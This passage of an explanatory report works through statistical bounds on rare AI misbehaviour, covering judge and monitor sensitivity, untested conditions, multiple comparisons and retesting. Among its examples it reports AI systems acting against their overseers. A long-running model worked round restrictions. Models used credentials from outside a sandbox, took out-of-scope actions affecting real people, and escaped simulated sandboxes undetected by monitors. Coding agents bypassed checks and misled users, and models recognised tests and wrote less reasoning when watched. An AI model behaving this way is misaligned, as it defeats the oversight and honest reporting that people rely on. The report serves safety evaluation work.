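where f is the false-positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in s and f, both of which they estimate from examples with human labels. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, already reports corrected rates of this kind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels.

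These methods work best for common behaviours. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels give an interval just under ten percentage points wide, which is useful for an accuracy of 70% but too wide to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question closest to the company's, whether a failure rate is below a tolerable level. It converts the tolerable rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in s and f. Its main example uses a tolerable rate of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

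Under the same formula, even a perfectly safe agent can fail when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 in 1,000, and the company estimates from 1,000 harmless transcripts that its judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the judge would have to flag fewer than 0.026% of transcripts for the agent to pass. It would flag 0.1% of a perfectly safe agent's transcripts by mistake, so that agent would fail. To give it an even chance of passing, the company would need about 3,300 harmless transcripts with human labels. It would then hardly need the judge, because 2,995 clean transcripts checked by people exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 directly.

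For a rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people check every flag, which removes nearly all the false positives, and to measure the detector's sensitivity, s, with staged events. The correction formula also fails when the detector flags nothing, because it gives a rate of zero or less whatever the sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate without separate human data. That is right for their check, which may have had no sensitivity. Where staged events have shown that s is well above zero, 3/(N × s) is still a valid bound on the true rate.

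Records from real use can make s hard to estimate even when they contain many errors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. They find that if the log records only that four errors occurred, an analyst can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the log conservatively.

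A monitor can have high overall accuracy and still miss a substantial share of dangerous cases. If only 12 of those 50,000 decisions involved real danger, a monitor that missed two of them would have a sensitivity of 83% and an accuracy of 99.992%. The log also may not show whether a decision was an error. A safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it. Developers face the same difficulty when a safeguard blocks an agent's command before it runs.

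### OpenAI's count of serious alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from the system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. The system uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' actions and written reasoning after each session, and passes suspicious cases to people. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

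Taking "tens of millions" as 10 million, to be cautious, the 95% upper bound on the rate of highest-level alerts is 1 in 3.3 million runs. Moderate alerts occurred in at most about 1 run in 10,000. The bound on serious events, as opposed to alerts, depends on the monitor's sensitivity to them:

| Sensitivity to the most serious events | 95% bound on their rate | Expected events in 10 million runs at that rate |
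|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| 90% | 1 in 3 million | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |

If the true number of runs was 50 million, every rate in the table is five times lower, but the last column stays the same, because the expected number of events is 3/s. Monitoring more traffic lowers the bound on the rate without lowering the number of serious events that may have gone unnoticed.

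OpenAI could not tell which row applied, because it acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. It had some indirect evidence. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but those cases were probably conspicuous, since employees report what they notice. The monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. An agent with hidden aims would have reason to be inconspicuous, so the monitor could be much less sensitive to scheming than to clumsy rule-breaking. The monitor must also grade severity correctly, because a serious case graded as moderate would leave the count of the most serious cases at zero.

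The runs were not independent either, because many shared a user, a body of code or a model version. If the 10 million runs came from 10,000 projects with 1,000 runs each, and r was 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 910,000. The bound would be about 1 in 300,000, even with perfect sensitivity.

Up to 0.1% of the traffic, or 10,000 runs in 10 million, was not monitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. These runs are not a random sample, so the absence of alerts elsewhere does not bound the rate among them. If all 10,000 had contained a serious event, the overall rate would have been 1 in 1,000, over 3,000 times the bound on alerts. That is very unlikely, but this judgement has to rest on knowledge of those set-ups.

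Two outside testers later found gaps in the monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). By the end of October 2026, OpenAI was using a newer system with several layers and testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Such tests can provide the missing estimate of sensitivity. For example, if a monitor caught 45 of 50 simulated attacks, its sensitivity to similar attacks would be at least 80% at 95% confidence.

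## When the model or its conditions change after the test

Suppose after 100,000 clean episodes the company moves the server agent to a newer model, gives it a tool for managing customers' cloud accounts, and lets it work overnight instead of stopping after ten minutes. The 0.003% bound does not cover this new agent, because it applies only to the combination of model, tasks, tools and run length that the company tested. Any claim about a different combination needs a further argument linking it to the test.

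It isn't always obvious which model a test covered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model, with stricter safeguards against misuse on Fable than on Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an older Claude model answers when Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so the update changed the share of Fable requests that each model answers.

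Outside evaluators may also test an early version of a model. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, evaluated Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research and published the results on 9 November, the day the model was released. Its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. A rate measured on such a snapshot applies to the released model only if nothing relevant changed in between.

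### A model built for longer tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI described its limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models that ran into a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way round the restriction. In one incident it found a way round after an hour. In another, each step could look acceptable by itself, but the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

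OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The failed assumption was that test conditions resemble those of use. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to the model's persistence, which may never show in tests designed for shorter runs. Running a thousand times as many of these tests would have lowered the bound for short runs but given no information about long ones.

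Engineers often confine an agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. A sandbox without holes would confine the next model too, but the case also weakens this reason for trusting earlier results. OpenAI's sandbox had a hole, and earlier models had a clean record partly because they gave up before finding it.

The effect of run length is easy to calculate if the risk is constant over time. Suppose the server agent's 100,000 clean episodes lasted ten minutes each, about 16,700 hours in all, and customers now want to run it for 100 hours at a stretch. If an attempt to disable logging is equally likely in every minute, a 100-hour run is equivalent to 600 test episodes. The 95% upper bound on the chance of an attempt in one such run is then

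1 − 0.05^(600/100,000) = 1.8%

But if the agent turns to the logs only after failing at something else for an hour, no ten-minute episode could contain an attempt, and the test puts no bound on how often attempts occur in the long runs.

The company could have spent the same 16,700 hours on 167 runs of 100 hours each. If all of them were clean, the bound for a long run would also be 1.8%, without the assumption that every minute carries the same risk. The drawback is less variety, since 167 runs start from at most 167 different tasks.

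### How far rates move

Anthropic tested several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, about a thirteenth as often. A new version can also be worse, or improve in one respect while getting worse in another. For example, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. If the server agent's true rate were at its bound of 0.003% and an update multiplied that rate by thirteen, the company should expect about 390 attempts in a million uses instead of 30.

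Test conditions can make a much larger difference than the model version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. By contrast, Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity tests found three incidents of unauthorised access, or 2 per 100,000 transcripts.

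Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later and much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. It found the same three incidents and the fourth that the first scan had missed, but nothing else as severe, which gives a rate of about 1 incident per 120 million transcripts.

These rates measure different things. The models and the definitions of an event differ, and only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for closer review. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The rate of 1 in 120 million is an average over the whole collection of transcripts, so it is a very poor guide to how likely an incident is in the next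 badly configured test.

Rates also differ between groups of users. Researchers examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of two behaviours, each in about 2% of sessions: weakening or bypassing a check on the agent's work without permission, and misleading the user about how well the work had gone. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of bypassed checks, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules for code review, and an agent can only bypass a review that someone has asked for. A company whose customers all require reviews might therefore see a rate of bypassed checks well above 2% with the same agents. The figures also can't be used to rank the models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

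Heavy users may see more misbehaviour than most people. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher says that he gives agents very difficult tasks and often leaves them unattended, and that this probably makes misbehaviour both more common and more visible. The rate he sees is a poor estimate of the average rate, but it may be a good estimate for a customer who plans to work the same way.

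A new model can also change the sensitivity of a detector that nobody has touched. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's work, describes a test in which researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. (The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so these escapes made up about 16% of all runs.)

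The monitor therefore caught at most 55% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 made. Staged events from an older model cannot establish how well a detector works on a new one. If a developer had measured a sensitivity of 85% on the older model and kept using that figure, the correct bound would be 3/(N × 0.55) or more, which is at least 55% higher than the bound the developer published.

### When part of real use was never tested

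The cost of leaving something out of a test can be worked out from the share of real use that it makes up. Call that share w. The overall rate is

(1 − w) × (rate on tested kinds of task) + w × (rate on the untested kind)

More trials of the tested kinds can push only the first term towards zero, so the overall bound is at least w times the highest possible rate on the untested kind, however large N is. If nobody knows anything about that rate, it could be 100%, and the bound is at least w.

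Suppose 1% of customers' tasks use the new cloud-account tool and none of the test tasks did. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the agent's overall rate of the dangerous behaviour when no trial shows it.

| Clean trials without the tool | Clean trials with the tool | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.016% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.005% |

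The last two rows bound each group of trials separately at 97.5% confidence, so that the total bound holds with at least 95% confidence. Adding 300 trials with the new tool lowers the overall bound by a factor of about 60, while adding nearly ten million trials without the tool does not visibly change it.

The problem is milder when the test included a kind of task, but too rarely. If full disks occur in 2% of customers' tasks but only 0.1% of test tasks, they are 20 times as common in use. If no other kind of task is under-represented by a larger factor, the overall rate in use is at most 20 times the rate under test conditions, and the bound rises from 0.003% to 0.06%. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task in the test and in use. It gives no bound if the test left out a kind of task that occurs in use, because the ratio is then infinite.

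The company also has to know w. It could draw 3,000 customer tasks at random and check that each belongs to a kind it has tested. If they all do, the rule of three limits w to 0.1%, but the overall bound is still more than 30 times the 0.003% from the test. Reducing the limit on w to 0.003% would take about 100,000 real tasks, and the company could instead test the agent directly on those. Someone also has to know which differences matter when sorting tasks into kinds, and a task description may well omit one of them, such as the disk being full.

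### Tests that the model recognises

If a model can always tell tests from real work, and behaves differently in tests, all real use is of an untested kind, so the share w is 1 and more trials of the same sort do not help.

A model that recognises only some tests leaves some evidence. Suppose it recognises a share g of the trials and never misbehaves in those, but behaves normally in the rest. Only N × (1 − g) trials then provide any information, and the bound on its rate in real use is

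3/(N × (1 − g))

When g is 50%, the bound doubles. When g is 96%, it is 25 times as high, so the bound from the server agent's 100,000 episodes rises from 0.003% to 0.075%. The company could compensate by running 25 times as many trials, provided that the unrecognised trials resembled ordinary work. They may not, because the tasks that don't look like tests could be the ones with the least opportunity for misbehaviour.

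The figure of 96% comes from a pre-release test reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of the runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, so a developer can't assume that the model took such a test for ordinary work.

It doesn't follow that g was 96%. The model may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was true, and it may have acted the same way whatever it concluded. The figure also needs a comparison with real use. If the model raised the same question in 96% of its ordinary tasks, the question would not distinguish tests from real work, and behaviour that depended on it would appear in both. The remaining 4% of runs may also have involved suspicion, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The same UK AISI research found that models can now solve harder problems without writing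 out their reasoning.

This uncertainty also affects the sandbox results. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the drop from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests, but the two percentages alone are not enough to tell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

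A direct experiment is more informative than a larger count. The company could give the agent the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with those signs removed, and compare how often it misbehaves. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI tried something similar and found that agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Their actions may or may not have changed too. If the dangerous behaviour never occurs in either version, the comparison is uninformative. The company would then have to use a milder behaviour that does occur and argue that the dangerous one responds to suspicion in the same way.

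### Tests from real use, staged release and continued counting

Drawing test tasks from real use, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations, makes the mix of tasks realistic and removes many of the signs of a test. But records of past use were collected with the old agent, and customers will bring different work once they learn that the new one has more tools and can run all night.

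Developers can also build tests from real incidents, and OpenAI found that doing better on such tests led to safer behaviour in use. However, a clean result on them can't bound the overall rate of misbehaviour, because the developer chose cases that had gone wrong and then worked to fix them. OpenAI also notes that replaying an incident will not always reproduce the misbehaviour, since models are random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If an unimproved model would repeat its mistake in 30% of replays, it has a 70% chance of passing one replay and about a 3% chance of passing ten.

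Real use can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to assess whether the model had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, code deleted a user's data after an ambiguous request, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained.

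This method is good for finding unfamiliar problems but not for counting them. If 10% of conversations showed a worsening mood and were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would contain only 18% of all violations. The method would also be nearly useless for the server agent, because customers would not get upset about log changes they had not noticed.

A staged release exposes the new agent to real conditions while few people depend on it. A company's own staff use an agent differently from its customers, so a month without the behaviour among staff gives a bound only for use by staff. If the company instead sends a random 1% of customers' tasks to the new agent, those tasks are a fair sample of current use, and the agent has no artificial test to recognise. The ordinary bound then applies if the tasks are independent. If customers submit a million tasks a day, ten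 days without the behaviour would provide 100,000 sampled tasks and bring the bound back to 0.003%.

But any event in those ten days affects a real customer. Ten days may also be too short to include unusual work such as year-end maintenance, and 1% of tasks may be too few to show what happens when many copies of the agent work on the same servers. Showing that the rate is much lower requires the same ratio of trials to uses as it does before release.

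Counting therefore has to continue after release and restart whenever the model changes. A smaller company that runs 1,000 episodes a day and updates its model every two weeks collects 14,000 trials of each version. Its bound for any one version never falls below about 0.021%, even if it goes ten years without an event. It could combine the counts across versions only by assuming that no update raises the rate much, and it would need evidence for that, such as results from running the old and new versions on the same tasks.

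Several weeks after restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. It did not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

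## Testing many behaviours, many models and many times

A developer usually looks for more than one behaviour. The company that built the server agent would also want to know whether it copies customers' data, creates accounts for itself or reports work it has not done. It will probably test several versions of the agent, and test again after each repair. Every extra test raises the chance that at least one result will be wrong by luck.

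### Upper bounds for several behaviours

Suppose the company wants an upper bound on the rate of each of 100 dangerous behaviours. A 95% bound can be too low up to 5% of the time. If all 100 rates were slightly above 3/N, about five of the behaviours would still never appear in the test, and the company would publish bounds for them that were too low.

To be 95% confident that every bound holds, the company can share the 5% equally among them, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With k behaviours, each bound may fail with probability 0.05/k, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, however the behaviours are related. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05/k gives a bound of about

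ln(k/0.05)/N

| Behaviours (k) | Bound on each rate | Bound for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/N | 0.030% |
| 10 | 5.3/N | 0.053% |
| 100 | 7.6/N | 0.076% |
| 1,000 | 9.9/N | 0.099% |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. For 100 behaviours, it would lower the bound only from the Bonferroni correction's 7.60/N to 7.58/N.

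The company needs no correction if it checked the same N episodes for all 100 behaviours and found none of them. It can treat the occurrence of any behaviour on the list as a single event. That event never occurred, so 3/N is an upper bound on its rate. No single behaviour can occur more often than that event, so 3/N also bounds each of the 100 rates.

This argument fails when each behaviour has its own test set. If the company divides 10,000 episodes into 100 sets, each designed to provoke one behaviour, only 100 episodes provide evidence about any one of them. Nobody looked for copied data in the episodes about logging, and those episodes may have offered no opportunity to copy any. If none of the 100 sets produces an event, the bound on each rate is about 3%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 episodes had tested every behaviour. The 3% bound holds for all 100 behaviours at once, because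 any behaviour with a higher rate would have produced an event in its own set at least 95% of the time. If some sets produce events and the company still wants bounds for the others, it needs the corrected figure of about 7.6%.

Even with shared episodes, the company can't use 3/N once a behaviour on the list has occurred. If it dropped that behaviour and pooled the rest, it would be using the results to choose the pool. If all 100 behaviours had a rate of 4/N, about two would be absent by chance, and a bound of 3/N would be too low for both.

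Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derived a bound for this situation that does not grow with the length of the list. For example, 58 new cancer cases among Māori women and girls under 30 included only 37 of the 75 cancer types in a New Zealand study. The Bonferroni bound on the share of cases belonging to any one unseen type is 12.6%, while Painsky's formula gives about 8.9%. The formula requires each trial to belong to exactly one category, but the number of categories can be unknown. For N = 10,000 trials, it gives a bound of about 9.9/N, so it improves on Bonferroni only when the list has more than about 1,000 entries.

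Choosing among models creates the same problem. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of the agent, tests each on N episodes and releases one that never showed the behaviour. If every version has a true rate of 3/N per episode, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The bound for the chosen version should be ln(20/0.05)/N, or about 6/N.

### False alarms among many comparisons

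A test can also suggest that a new agent is worse than the old one. Developers often judge such a difference by its *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two agents behave alike. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as a finding. If the company compares 200 behaviours and none has changed, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same calculation for 60 tests, where the expected number is three.

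The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons and a 5% threshold, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/200, or 0.025%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%. *You've Changed* (2025) uses this correction when comparing many features of a language model's text to detect whether someone has modified the model.

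A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of findings that are false. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. If the comparisons are independent, at most 5% of the findings should be false on average, so a list of 40 might contain two false ones.

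The choice of correction method can change a study's results considerably. In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, a substantial proportion of the findings remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but fewer did after Holm's method, a slightly more sensitive version of Bonferroni.

All these corrections make a real danger easier to miss. Suppose long records show that the old agent restarts a server without permission in 1 out of 10,000 episodes, and the new one does so six times as often. In a test of 10,000 episodes, four unauthorised restarts would be significant at the 5% level in a single comparison, and the new agent would produce at least four 85% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 comparisons, the company would need at least seven, which the new agent would produce only 39% of the time. Controlling the false discovery rate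 helps little if this is the only behaviour that has changed, because the limits loosen only as findings accumulate.

### Which error matters more

Correcting an upper bound for multiple tests makes a developer more cautious because it guards against false reassurance, but correcting a list of alarms makes the developer less cautious. For this reason, drug regulators hesitate to apply the usual corrections to side effects. ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline, accepts adjustments for multiple tests in safety analyses, but warns that missing a real effect is usually the greater concern. The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Investigating a false alarm about stolen data takes some engineers a few days, while missing a real theft could mean customers lose their data.

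But false alarms can also make an agent less safe. If ten of eleven alarms are false, engineers may spend their time retraining the agent to remove problems it never had, which may introduce new ones. They may also stop taking alarms seriously. A developer who ignored the number of comparisons could delay every release indefinitely, since 200 comparisons will nearly always produce an alarm.

A lenient search followed by a strict retest seems better than a strict test alone, because most of the harm from a false alarm comes from acting on it before checking. Suppose each of the 200 comparisons needs its own 10,000 episodes, and the company flags any behaviour that occurs at least four times when one occurrence was expected. It will flag about four unchanged behaviours and, 85% of the time, the unauthorised restarts. It then runs 30,000 fresh episodes for each of the five flagged behaviours,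 with a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. The two stages together have an 84% chance of detecting the real change, compared with 39% for the strict test alone. The retests add 150,000 episodes to the original two million.

### Behaviours defined after reading the transcripts

Sometimes a reviewer notices a behaviour that nobody had planned to look for. Suppose the reviewer reads the transcripts and finds that the new agent renamed log files in six episodes and the old one never did. If both agents have the same rate and the same number of episodes, the chance that all six cases come from the new one is 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which is small enough to look like a real difference between the agents.

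The calculation would be right if the company had chosen this behaviour in advance, but the reviewer could have noticed any pattern in the transcripts. If there were 1,000 harmless oddities, each occurring six times in total and equally likely in either agent, about 16 would occur only in the new agent. The relevant probability is the chance that some striking pattern would turn up. Nobody can calculate it, or apply a Bonferroni correction, without knowing k, the number of patterns the reviewer might have noticed.

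A definition can also change in the developer's favour. If reviewers see one attempt to disable logging and decide that it doesn't count because the command failed, the count falls from one to zero and the bound from 4.7/N to 3/N. The new definition may be reasonable, but the 3/N bound is not valid for the episodes that prompted the change.

The company can fix this by writing down the definition, running new episodes under the same conditions and counting only the events in those episodes. An ordinary p-value or upper bound is valid for the new sample, because its results could not have influenced the definition. The company can also split existing transcripts at random, let reviewers explore one half and keep the other half unread until the test.

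The fresh sample should usually be larger than the first. Reviewers tend to notice behaviours that happened to be unusually common in what they read, so the true rate is often lower than the observed one. If the agent's real rate of renaming log files is 3 in 10,000, another 10,000 episodes have a 5% chance of including no cases. That result would not invalidate the first six cases, because one confirmed transcript is enough to prove that the agent can rename log files. The new sample is needed only for claims about how often the agent does so, or whether it does so more than the old agent.

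AI systems that search for patterns in other models' behaviour make this problem more common. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several such systems on tasks such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without a statistical check, between 40% and nearly 100% of the patterns each system reported were false. The researchers then used half of each system's queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, with a correction for multiple tests. This reduced the share of false discoveries to about the 10% target, but also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. They also caution that a pattern may hold only for prompts generated in one way, and that a fresh sample generated in the same way would not reveal this.

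### Retesting after a repair

A developer who finds a dangerous behaviour will normally try to fix it and test again. Each new test gives a bad system another chance to pass. A system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of completing 4,603 trials without an event. If the developer makes twenty attempts and none of the fixes works, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. Failed tests are also short, because they stop at the first event, after about 1,000 trials on average.

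Littlewood and Wright studied this problem for the reactor shutdown software. They point out that repeating the original test after each repair ignores the failure, which is evidence that the software may be poor. Some people had regarded this procedure as conservative because it also ignored the software's earlier successes.

Their rule counts every trial since testing began, including those that failed. With a uniform prior and a target of 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, the first test needs 4,602 clean trials, and a system with one failure needs 6,635 trials in total. If the failure comes at trial 1,000, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 trials without failing. If it comes at trial 2,033, the repaired system needs another 4,602, the same number the first test required, and if it comes later, the system needs fewer.

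Under the target they prefer, an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 trials, every failure makes the next test longer:

| Failures so far | Total trials for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total trials for an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

With the second target, a failure at trial 1,000 would mean 8,681 more clean trials instead of 5,635.

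The rule also has to allow for how engineers run tests. The reactor's engineers grouped trials by type of accident, such as a broken pipe. A random order might have put a different failure first, so they could not stop at the first failure and had to finish all 4,602 trials before using the totals. One failure would lead to a second test of 2,033 trials, and another failure in that test would lead to a third of 1,767. A company that runs its agent's tasks in batches should also finish all the trials in a test before using the totals.

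The rule assumes that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad repair could introduce a new fault and make the system much worse. Retraining an AI model carries a similar risk because it can change behaviour unrelated to the fault it was meant to correct. The developer also needs new test tasks, because a model retrained on the tasks it failed may have learned to handle only those.

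### Methods that allow testers to stop at any time

Chance passes accumulate even with the first target in the table. If a system's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and no repair works, its chance of passing within twenty tests is about 5%. That is much lower than 18%, but it is five times the 1% one would expect from the confidence level, and it rises with further attempts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value, and can stop whenever it looks good, will eventually get a false finding.

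Checking the results often during a test is harmless if the only way to pass is to complete a fixed number of trials without an event. It is a problem if the tester can choose a favourable moment to stop, for example by extending a test after an event until the bound looks acceptable.

Newer methods remain valid no matter how often testers check the results or when they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against a claim, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Suppose a tester starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the server agent disables logging in at least 1 in 1,000 episodes. Each clean episode multiplies the money by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%, and each attempt to disable logging divides it by ten. On average, the tester breaks even if the agent's rate is 1 in 1,000 and loses money if the rate is higher.

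By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 100 dollars in such a game is at most 1%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds even if the tester never commits to a sample size. A tester who reaches 100 dollars can therefore reject the claim with 99% confidence, no matter how many times they paused, looked at the results or considered stopping.

Reaching 100 dollars takes 5,115 clean episodes, about 11% more than the 4,603 the fixed test needs. If one event occurs, the total rises to 7,673 episodes, compared with 6,635 under Littlewood and Wright's first target. In return, an agent whose rate stays at 1 in 1,000 or above has at most a 1% chance of ever passing, however many ineffective repairs the company makes.

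If a repair might make the agent worse, the company should not carry over money won by an earlier version. It can instead start again with each version and divide the 1% among the tests, allowing half for the first, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. The first version then needs 5,296 clean trials to pass, the second 5,989 and the third 6,682, an increase of about 693 each time. The chance that any version with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more passes is still at most 1%.

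Zhou and colleagues apply the betting method to auditors who choose each new test case based on earlier results. Such an auditor looks for difficult cases, so the results can't be used to estimate the average rate. The auditor can instead test whether the model performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of inputs, sometimes with as few as 20 observations. Finding a bad group shows that the model has a weakness, but failing to find one certifies the model only if the auditor's method would eventually have found any weakness that existed. This is hard to establish for a team of people trying out ideas.

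Madras and colleagues also use betting to decide how many queries to use on each suspected pattern. Their method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same 10% limit on false discoveries.

### Behaviours that nobody listed

None of these methods covers a kind of behaviour that the company never thought of and no reviewer noticed, but the trials provide some indirect evidence about how much remains unseen. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to use such evidence while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

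Suppose reviewers sort the agent's 10,000 episodes by type of behaviour, and 40 types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode will show a new type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If one episode is removed from the record, its type will be missing from the rest only if that episode was the sole example. The share of episodes for which this is true estimates how often one more episode would show a new type.

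Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to *fuzzing*, in which a program tests other software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library and recorded which path through the code each input took. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, giving an estimated 7 in a million chance that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had caused a crash. An input that triggers an undiscovered kind of crash also counts as new, so Böhme uses the estimate as an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input will expose a fault.

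For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a tighter limit of 1 in 42 million, if the inputs were independent. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for behaviour that no detector is designed to catch. But most new behaviour is harmless, and the estimate does not distinguish it from dangerous behaviour. In a million uses of the server agent, an estimate of 0.4% implies up to 4,000 episodes of types that did not appear in the test. These might include the theft of a customer's data, or they might all be unusual ways of formatting a report.

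The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers sort the episodes. If they treat every transcript as its own type, the estimate is 100%, and if they use only a few broad types, it may be zero. The estimate is imprecise for rare events. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives its worst-case average squared error as about 0.61/N, where N is the number of trials. For 10,000 trials, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points. The error is usually much smaller when few types occur only once, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that no unseen types remain.

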